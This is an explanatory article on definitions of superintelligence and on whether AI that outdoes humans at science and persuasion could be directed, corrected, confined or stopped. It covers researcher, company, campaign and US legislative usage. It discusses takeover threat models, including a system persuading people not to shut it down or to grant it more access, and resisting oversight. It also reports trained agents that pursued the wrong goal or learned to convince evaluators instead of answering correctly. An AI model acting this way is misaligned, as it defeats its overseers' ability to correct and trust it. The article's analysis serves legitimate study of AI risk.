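# Superintelligence: what the word means, and whether AI that surpasses humans at science and persuasion could be controlled

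## The claim and what control means

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human cognitive ability. Definitions differ on how broadly it must do so, by how much, and compared with whom. A common claim in public debate is that an AI system that outperformed every human at science and at persuasion would be a superintelligence, and that people could not control it. Science matters to this claim because it produces new technology, including better AI. Persuasion matters because any off switch depends on a person to use it, and a persuasive enough system might convince that person not to.

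Some versions of the claim rely on the meaning of the word "superintelligence". The journalist Jonathan Cook, who is otherwise more worried about billionaires, writes in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (2026) that "by definition, no one will have any idea what it can do". Other versions rely on a particular ability. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) ranks superhuman manipulation as a key capability in many of the most likely routes by which AI could take over. Testing any of these versions requires defining some terms and then deciding what "control" means.

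### Models, training and goals

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They first build a neural network, a web of simple calculations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers. A computer then runs the network on examples or tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the numbers so that the next results score slightly better. After enough rounds, the network can translate or write software. The result is a very large file of numbers, and the developers only partly understand why it works.

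An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. A system that compares flights, picks one and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists flight prices is barely one.

A system has a goal, in the sense that matters for control, if its behaviour keeps steering toward some outcome as circumstances change. It need not have feelings or wishes. Training shapes goals only indirectly, and a system can learn a different goal from the one intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an agent trained to collect a coin. During training the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot. It could still find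 its way around, but it had learned to head for a location, and nobody could have told the difference from its scores until the coin moved. In another experiment in the survey, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals match what its developers or users intend. Both experiments are small cases of misalignment.

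### Four kinds of control

Control over an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct, confine and stop it, whatever its own goals favour. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers covers three of these, describing the risk that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, 2025). Confinement appears in other definitions, including one collected in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), in which a future system escapes all human efforts to contain its impact.

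Directing a system means getting it to do what one asks, but a request can be interpreted in several ways. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car halts in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because a workout would do the passenger good. The car's guesses about the passenger become more useful with each type of control, but the passenger's words count for less. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set aside the two extremes and place loss of control in the middle,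 at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

They say "developers" on purpose. A user directs a system by typing instructions, but the developer has already trained it to refuse some of them, and the developer's wishes usually prevail when the two conflict. Uuk and colleagues point out that better alignment with the developer can therefore mean less control for the user. A government directs the system indirectly, by making rules for the developer.

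Correction means changing the system itself after it has gone wrong, and this is almost always up to whoever holds the file of numbers. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, users can complain and a government can order a fix, but the company has to make the change. Some developers publish the file instead, which lets anyone retrain a copy but leaves nobody able to correct all the copies.

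Confinement limits what an AI system can reach. Bengio and colleagues say the stakes depend on how critical the systems it touches are, what channels it has to the outside world, and which actions it has permission to take. A customer service chatbot has few ways to affect the outside world, while an agent with access to cloud computing could, in principle, set up new machines to run on. Many separate people and institutions make these decisions. A hospital decides for its own records, and an individual who lets an agent into an email account decides for that account. Stix and colleagues worry that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, which would make persuasive skill a way out of confinement.

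How much of an AI's activity someone can stop depends on who they are, although stopping looks like the simplest of the four abilities. A user can close a session, but the same model goes on serving millions of other people. The developer can switch off its own servers. A government can order that shutdown within its borders, but not abroad, and not for a stolen copy that it cannot find.

Humanity as a whole holds none of these powers directly. It has no servers or office that issues orders, and it acts, if at all, through governments and companies. Yet Yampolskiy describes the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. This makes "people could not control it" ambiguous. If one company had complete control of a system, the system might still look to everyone outside the company much like one that nobody controlled.

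### Control over the machine and control over one's affairs

All four abilities are kinds of power over a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this is the wrong place to start, and criticize much of the writing on loss of control for never establishing what control is. They start with people, and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without help, and nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery, because they can't do it reliably. Power over a thing is also not enough to achieve a goal, since a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry.

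On their account, being in control takes four things. People must be able to set and revise goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. Their responses must be varied and strong enough to match whatever disturbs their plans, a condition the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the people and subsystems they rely on must have goals that fit together well enough.

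This view separates losing control of what people care about from losing command of the machine, which public debate tends to treat as the same thing. People can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence would be losing their ability to do their job, though no AI system had resisted anyone. People can also keep control of what they care about without commanding the machine. Chin and colleagues compare this to a delivery company, which does not steer its trucks but sets routes, offers bonuses, and depends on the drivers' goals agreeing with its own where the two interact. The drivers' other goals, such as learning the guitar, are irrelevant.

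This definition is so broad that, according to its source, AI far below superintelligence can already cause loss of control, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Saying that superintelligence would cause loss of control in this sense would mean very little, because almost any disruptive technology takes some control away from somebody. The public claim is about a machine that people cannot direct, correct, confine or stop, so it needs the narrower meaning. But the broader meaning is a reminder that losing power over a machine matters to the extent that people then lose the ability to run their own lives, which has to be shown separately. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey, also points out that control over the machine is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

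### Safe without being controlled

The delivery drivers also show how control differs from alignment. The company gets its parcels delivered partly because it could stop the drivers, which is control, but largely because their goals fit its own, which is alignment.

Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. In their view, a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, and enough outside safeguards might keep even a misaligned one in check, though they add that researchers dispute whether any safeguards would be enough for a highly capable system. Whether alignment is sufficient depends on what control means. A system far more capable than its developers might shut down on request because accepting shutdown is among its goals. The developers would get everything they ask for, but they could not force the system to comply if its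 goals were different. They therefore would not control it in the strict sense, which requires control to hold whatever the system's goals are.

Such a system might still be safe. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a narrow control problem from a wide one. The narrow problem is how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem is how to make sure that the system turns out to be good for people, and solving it need not solve the narrow one. Saying that people could not control the system is therefore a prediction of disaster only if one adds that its goals would be wrong. But relying on alignment without control leaves no second safeguard if the developers have misjudged the system's goals, as the coin researchers could easily have done.

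### Hard, uncontrolled by default, or impossible

"Cannot be controlled" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

In its mildest reading, the claim that superintelligence could not be controlled can mean that control would be hard. Ordinary evidence can support or weaken this reading, such as how often safeguards fail in tests, what they cost, and whether they get better or worse as models grow more capable. Someone who accepts it may conclude only that developers should spend more on safety and start early.

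The claim can mean that people would lose control of such a system by default, unless somebody did something quite different from current practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues along these lines. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if developers reach superintelligence while their knowledge and techniques are still close to today's, but it also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also limits its warning to superintelligent systems that their makers have not purposefully built to respect human values. Evidence for this reading has to cover both what present training methods produce at higher levels of ability and what developers are likely to do about it. A new method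 or a treaty could make the prediction false.

The claim can also mean that control is impossible. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes Yampolskiy as saying that the problems of AI safety are "not just difficult, they are impossible to solve". Failed safeguards can't establish this, however many there are, because the next one might work. Establishing it takes an argument that covers every possible design and every possible method of control, and a single workable method would refute it. Yampolskiy's remarks are about perfect and perpetual safety for a system that keeps improving and modifying itself, which is a stricter standard than many machines people already live with meet.

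People usually claim that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, but most of the evidence they offer is about how difficult control would be or about current practice.

### The steps the claim needs

Between "better than any human at science and persuasion" and "people could not control it" lie several steps, which the short version leaves out:

1. Scientific and persuasive ability on this scale would give the system power over people.
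2. The system would have goals that conflict with theirs.
3. It could defeat their attempts to correct it or shut it down.
4. Its overseers, meaning the people, institutions or trusted AI systems that check its work, could not notice the conflict in time.

Each step rules out one way things could go well. A brilliant system without power over people is only an adviser. A powerful system whose goals match those of the people around it may be safe, as noted above, whether or not anyone controls it. If people can still retrain a system or switch it off, they can fix a conflict between its goals and theirs. The last step concerns timing. A system that could resist shutdown once it was running hospitals and laboratories might be unable to resist while it was still on a test server, so overseers who spotted the problem then could still act.

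Researchers who set out the argument in full divide it in much the same way, but they add conditions that the common claim leaves out. Bengio and colleagues say loss of control requires that a system has the capabilities to undermine control, that it has a propensity to use them that way, and that people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The common claim includes only the first condition. Two of the four premises in the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument, as summarised by Uuk and colleagues, are that AI able to disempower humanity is feasible by 2100 and that somebody will build it. The common claim assumes the system already exists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the same summary, worries only about systems that combine advanced capabilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness, which roughly means that they can make and carry out plans and understand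 their own position in the world. Being the best at science and persuasion does not obviously require either. A system could in principle produce superb papers and speeches on request and do nothing in between, so anyone who makes the claim must also explain why the system would be an agent.

The argument works only if all four steps hold, so confidence in its conclusion should be lower than confidence in any one step. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 81 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but a person can find every step likely and still think the conclusion less likely than not. The calculation covers only this route to losing control. People might also lose control passively, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems that they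 trust, or that their competitors already use, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to take back. This could happen without conflicting goals or resistance to shutdown.

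## How researchers define superintelligence

Most researchers' definitions of superintelligence require more than unrivalled ability at science and persuasion. The public claim is based on the assumption that a machine with those two abilities would qualify.

Before the word "superintelligence" was in use, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected it to design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones, in an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

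People who quote this passage often leave out the proviso, according to an essay on Gizmodo. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His proviso describes an unusual kind of control, which lasts only as long as the machine keeps helping. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that what mattered would be giving machines "the aim of serving human beings", which today would count as alignment. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later answered, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that a machine like Good's would not be humankind's tool. Good and Vinge meant the same machine but disagreed about whether anyone could control it, so its definition can't settle that question.

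Good's definition does specify the breadth of the machine's abilities (all intellectual activities), the margin (far ahead), and the comparison class (any one person). Later authors have changed all three.

### Breadth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) set a slightly looser standard than "all" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the best human brains in "practically every field", and gave scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom as examples. The public claim includes something close to scientific creativity and one social skill, persuasion, but not wisdom.

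Bostrom seems to have changed his mind about whether intelligence includes wisdom. In his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he counted wisdom as part of intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the word famous, he separates the two. He describes wisdom as getting the important things approximately right, and imagines a huge, superbly coordinated organisation that can invent most kinds of technology but neglects to guard against its own extinction. It grows explosively for a while and then collapses. If it were capable enough, it would still be a superintelligence. By this later standard, a machine could be superintelligent and also make a catastrophic mistake.

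In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divide intelligence into prediction, which is working out what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of either kind, as long as the problem leaves room to do better than humans. Noughts and crosses leaves no room, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. Much of science is prediction, and persuasion is steering somebody's beliefs, but the two are only a small part of what the definition covers, because many other activities, such as running a company or fighting a war, also involve steering. Because the definition includes steering, a superintelligence would also be good at bringing about chosen outcomes,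 which matters to their argument that building one would kill everyone.

The broadest definition replaces fields with a sum over every task that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the informal idea that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

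Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which here means any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze or a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward lies between 0 and 1.
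- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit in the program.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a complex one with a 5-bit program, weighted 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that collects 0.8 of the reward in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent that collects 0.5 of the reward in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one scores 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.094. The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, even though it does much worse in the complex environment.

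Nobody can calculate the exact score. There are infinitely many environments, but the more basic obstacle is that no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that simulates a given environment. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through the environments one by one until it found one with a K of over a billion bits, and then simulate it. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the value of K it had just computed. A search can keep finding shorter programs for an environment, but in general it can't establish that it has found the shortest, because some of the remaining candidates may run forever and no general method identifies all of those. Researchers can approximate the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments.

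The weights also make the formula a poor guide to the abilities in the public claim. An environment that contains a human being to persuade presumably takes a very long program to describe. Even if that program were only 1,000 bits long, the environment's weight would be less than one part in 10^300, so exceptional skill at persuasion would add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter also set no threshold for superintelligence. Their formula gives theorists a useful description of what it would mean to be good at everything, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

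### Margin

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define an artificial superintelligence as a general AI system that outperforms all humans. They set no minimum margin. Their levels compare AI systems with people. A system at the second-highest level performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and one at the top level, "superhuman", outperforms everyone. They also separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, so it is not a superintelligence.

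Other researchers reserve the term for AI far more intelligent than any human. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Bostrom suggests thinking of a superintelligent AI as smart in the way that an average human is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

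Nobody has a scale that measures intelligence as far above the human level as these comparisons imply. Bostrom says that if people somehow established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, they would have no idea what it could do. He adds that it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving IQ tests, with less general intelligence than an ordinary adult.

Bostrom also distinguishes superintelligences by the kind of advantage they might have over humans. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees. Bostrom points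 out that some people with otherwise normal minds cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, which suggests that particular talents need particular brain circuits. There may be other talents for which no human has the circuits.

The way a superintelligence surpasses humans affects how well people can check its work. A person might need a lifetime to check what a fast mind wrote in a week, but a person could have taken each step. The reasoning of a quality superintelligence might contain steps that no person could follow, however long they had.

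### Comparison class

Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they are not superintelligent, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

By 2014 Bostrom had broadened his definition to include groups. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once. The planet as a whole would be a superintelligence even if nobody there were smarter than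 the smartest people on Earth. Humanity today doesn't qualify, because Bostrom's baseline is the early twenty-first century, but he thinks it might come close if the baseline were the Ice Age.

The first of these definitions compares a machine with the best human brain, and the second compares a group with everything that exists now, including large organisations. These standards are far apart in science, where some projects, such as designing and building a particle accelerator, are beyond any physicist working alone. A machine could outperform every individual scientist and still discover less in a year than all of them working together.

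The word therefore has a weak sense, AI that outperforms every individual human at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a strong sense, AI that outperforms humanity working together. People who worry about AI seizing power have started to give the two separate names, partly because they see "superintelligence" increasingly used for systems that are merely very good at a few things. One proposal reserves "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole, and calls the lesser kind "moderate". Its proposer thinks people could build a moderate superintelligence without everyone dying, but that running many of them would still be dangerous.

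Other participants in that discussion found problems with the line between the two:

- Whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence. The same system could be overwhelming in a careless world and manageable in a well-prepared one.
- Humanity rarely works together. An AI in a conflict with people would face only the part of humanity that managed to coordinate, and could win without being smarter than everyone combined.
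- Copies complicate the count. A thousand copies of a moderate system might amount to a thousand separate rivals or to a single very large one, depending on how well they coordinate.

The second and third objections both imply that the gap between the weak and strong senses is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest. A system that is superintelligent only in the weak sense could approach the strong one if its owner ran enough copies that worked well together, or if the people opposing it could not agree on what to do.

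Bostrom's list of "superpowers" applies something like the strong sense to one skill at a time. Since no single score shows what an AI can achieve, he lists six tasks that would matter to a system trying to gain power: intelligence amplification (improving its own or another system's intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, a skill is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Because the rest of civilization includes other AI systems, a machine could lose a superpower if its rivals improved, even if its own skill stayed the same.

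### Where the science-and-persuasion system falls

The public claim does not say what its system can do besides science and persuasion. The table compares the system with each definition.

| Definition | Breadth | Margin | Comparison class | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far ahead | Any one person | No, two activities are too few |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | Much smarter | The best human brains | No, though it has one of his three examples and part of another |
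| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | All environments a computer could simulate | No threshold | None | No answer is possible |
| Chalmers | Intelligence in general | As a human is ahead of a mouse | The most intelligent human | Not on the stated facts |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly ahead | Humans | No |
| Bostrom's superpowers | Six strategic tasks | Substantially ahead | The rest of civilization combined | It might have two or three of the six, if its lead is large enough |
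| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead | All humans | It is superhuman, but perhaps only narrowly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Almost all prediction and steering | Much more capable | Any one human | No |
| Strong sense | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Any lead | Humanity working together | No |

The first half of the public claim is false by most of these definitions if "science and persuasion" means just those two abilities. But a system can be impossible to control even if it does not meet the definition of a superintelligence. Whether it meets the definition matters less than which other abilities it might lack, and whether being so good at science would give it those abilities.

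Strategy is the ability least certain to come with scientific ability. Rival governments and security teams change their behaviour to defeat an opponent, which scientific problems do not do. Skill at persuasion helps somewhat, because it requires a good understanding of what other people believe and how they will react. Still, changing one person's mind is a much smaller task than outmanoeuvring several organisations that watch one another and adapt.

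Whether a system needs long-term planning to surpass humans at science depends on what counts as scientific research. A system that only answers questions needs little ability to plan, because people choose the problems, split them into parts and decide what to try after a failure. But those choices are a large part of a senior scientist's work. A system that outperforms every human at research as a whole must be able to run projects that last for years, and some of that skill would probably carry over to other tasks.

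Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but the people who deploy a system can still choose a lower one. The same model could answer questions for one laboratory and run another by itself. Its owners would have an obvious reason to give it more autonomy.

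A system could be skilled at science without being able to carry out experiments. Mathematics needs little equipment, but much of biology and chemistry requires a person or a robot to do the physical work. Several of the definitions above do not require physical ability. *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks from its definition, so even an artificial superintelligence by that standard might be unable to pick up a test tube, though a persuasive one could ask people to do the lab work.

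Bostrom is unsure whether anyone could build a system with such lopsided abilities. He can imagine an engineering AI that designs molecular machines, including computers and weapons, from a rough description of what the user wants, and is useless at everything else. But to do the job properly, the AI might have to understand ambiguous requests, foresee how its designs would behave in the real world, cope with malfunctions, and work out how to get materials. An AI that could do all this would have quite broad abilities. He also suspects that building a machine with any one of the six superpowers is "AI-complete", or as hard as building an AI with general human-level intelligence. If he is right, developers who could make the science-and-persuasion system could probably also make a more general one.

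A specialist could also broaden itself. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which covers the problems it can solve as it is, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after building better tools or minds. AI research is a science, so a system better at it than any human might be able to design the strategic and planning skills it lacked, or a successor that had them. Superintelligence would then be within its indirect reach, but the system would still need computers and time, and either permission to use them or a way around the people refusing it. Its overseers could therefore keep it from building a superintelligence by withholding what it needed, an option they would not have with a system already beyond control.

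## How companies, campaigners and lawmakers use the word

Most researchers define superintelligence by what it can do and leave open whether anyone could control it. Companies, campaigners and politicians often make control part of the definition, with some using the word for AI that no one could control and others for AI designed to be controllable. Since September 2026, the US government has also used it for AI of every kind.

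### Companies

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has one of the most demanding definitions of superintelligence. In April 2026 it published a policy paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, proposing measures such as a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper counts AI systems as superintelligent if they can outdo the cleverest people, even when those people have AI to help them. Such systems would have to outperform people using AI, who are harder to beat than the same people working alone and who improve whenever their tools do.

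How hard the definition is to meet depends on which AI the experts may use. If they can use the system they are competing against, they can match it by handing in its answers. The system would then outperform them only if they made the results worse, perhaps by overruling good answers or slowing the work down. If the experts have only weaker tools, the system could meet the definition while people still had something to add. This matters for control because people who check an advanced system's work are likely to use AI. The definition does not imply that they would fail, since checking work can be easier than doing it. OpenAI treats loss of control as a risk, not as part of the definition. In its paper, the company calls for "playbooks" for containing dangerous systems already in circulation, including any that have started to replicate on their own.

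Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a different test two months earlier. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports a speech in New Delhi in which Altman said that superintelligence would, "at some point on its development curve", run a major company better than any executive, himself included. Running a company takes a good deal of persuasion but not much science. It also takes long-term planning and strategy against competitors, the abilities that a system that surpasses humans at science and persuasion is most likely to lack. Altman's wording allows for an early superintelligence that could not yet do the job, so his test isn't quite a definition.

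In the same speech, Altman said that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. That threshold concerns quantity, so enough copies of a mediocre system might reach it even if no copy could outperform a single expert. He also said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, but checking that prediction would first require choosing between his tests.

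Microsoft has a superintelligence team, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, uses the word in two senses. The first is AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks and probably keeps improving. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says he has met nobody with a "reassuring answer" to how people could contain such a system or align it with their interests. They would have to do so constantly and forever, with every company and government taking part.

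Microsoft wants to build superintelligence in the second sense. In a shorter announcement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), Suleyman defines "humanist superintelligence" as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This describes an intention, and designs can fail. The essay goes further and promises an AI that always serves human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". No engineering could guarantee that. The promise holds only by definition, because a Microsoft system that stopped serving human interests would no longer count as humanist superintelligence.

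Suleyman also argues that humanist superintelligence should be easier to contain than a single system that can do everything, because it would consist mainly of specialist systems with limited autonomy. This argument does not depend on the definition. His example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Human doctors solve about 20 percent at most. Morris and colleagues would probably class MAI-DxO with AlphaFold, as superhuman but too narrow to be a superintelligence.

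How much specialisation would help depends on the specialities. Besides medical AI, Suleyman wants AI that discovers new materials and helps to achieve fusion power. He also wants an AI companion for everyone who would like one, which would disagree with its user when it thought they were making a mistake. A company that succeeded at all of these would have AI with great scientific ability and a daily influence on what many people think. That is close to the combination in the public claim, though the two abilities might belong to separate systems.

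Meta, which owns Facebook, prefers a third adjective, "personal". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, to help people pursue their own goals. The adjective describes who would direct the system rather than how capable it would be. Calling the system personal assumes that an ordinary user could direct it.

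### Campaigners

The best-known campaign against superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It has more than 71,000 signatures and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it.

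The institute gives two definitions. The petition's introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lowers this to "most cognitive tasks" and drops "significantly". A system slightly better than every human at 60 percent of cognitive tasks and useless at the rest would be a superintelligence by the announcement's definition but not by the petition's.

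The signatories differ even more in their comments for the announcement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio talks about systems that surpass "most individuals" at most cognitive tasks, which is a much lower bar than surpassing everyone. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thinks that when technology companies talk about building superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising, which is much closer to existing products.

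The signatories also disagree about control. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" result in "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If he is right, the prohibition would be permanent, because scientists could never agree that anyone would develop superintelligence controllably. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed the statement, says it is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text fits Russell's reading better, since a condition that nobody could meet would have little point.

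The institute released a US opinion poll with the petition. According to Hardin, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development.

The 64 percent figure is evidence of caution, but it does not show that most Americans think superintelligence would be uncontrollable. People could agree with the statement whether they expect scientists to solve the problem in five years or never. The announcement also gives no figures on what respondents took "superintelligence" to mean, which may have ranged from a cleverer chatbot to a machine that could outthink humanity.

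Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which is more than the poll shows. He appears to have subtracted the 5 percent who support unregulated development from 100. The remainder would include anyone who was undecided and people who would be happy with a race that had some rules.

### Bills in Congress

For a petition, a loose definition may be good enough, but a law needs to specify what it covers. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a government testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics,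 or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

1. It can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It has the potential to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" so that it might plausibly get around human control or oversight, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

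The first characteristic requires an agent, so a system that surpassed humans at science and persuasion but only answered questions would not qualify unless someone could easily turn it into an agent. The second requires AI only to match humans at most things, and it does not specify which humans.

The third brings control into the definition, but it requires only that the AI have the potential to change itself in a way that could plausibly defeat oversight. A system that had always followed instructions might still qualify, because nobody could rule out that it would one day stop. The bill also defines AI as technology that works toward "human-defined objectives". The senators presumably did not intend it, but read literally, this definition might exclude a machine that had abandoned every objective people gave it, in which case the machine could not be artificial superintelligence either.

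They define loss of control separately, and much more broadly. It occurs if an AI system does any one of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown
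- behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity.

Only the sixth condition is close to what people usually fear from superintelligence. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs when its operator told it to write one meets the first, and the agent described earlier that ran past the coin meets the fifth. By this definition, people lose control of AI all the time, even when the AI isn't very capable. Someone could therefore cite many "loss-of-control" incidents under the bill without showing that anyone had failed to stop a machine.

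Another bill uses nearly the same level of ability to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records a July 2025 proposal for a Defense Department committee on AGI. The version on congress.wiki defines AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence also requires autonomy and the potential to escape oversight, but it doesn't require greater intelligence.

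In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it in two ways, and an AI system that met either definition would be illegal. The first covers a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by toppling or weakening the US government.

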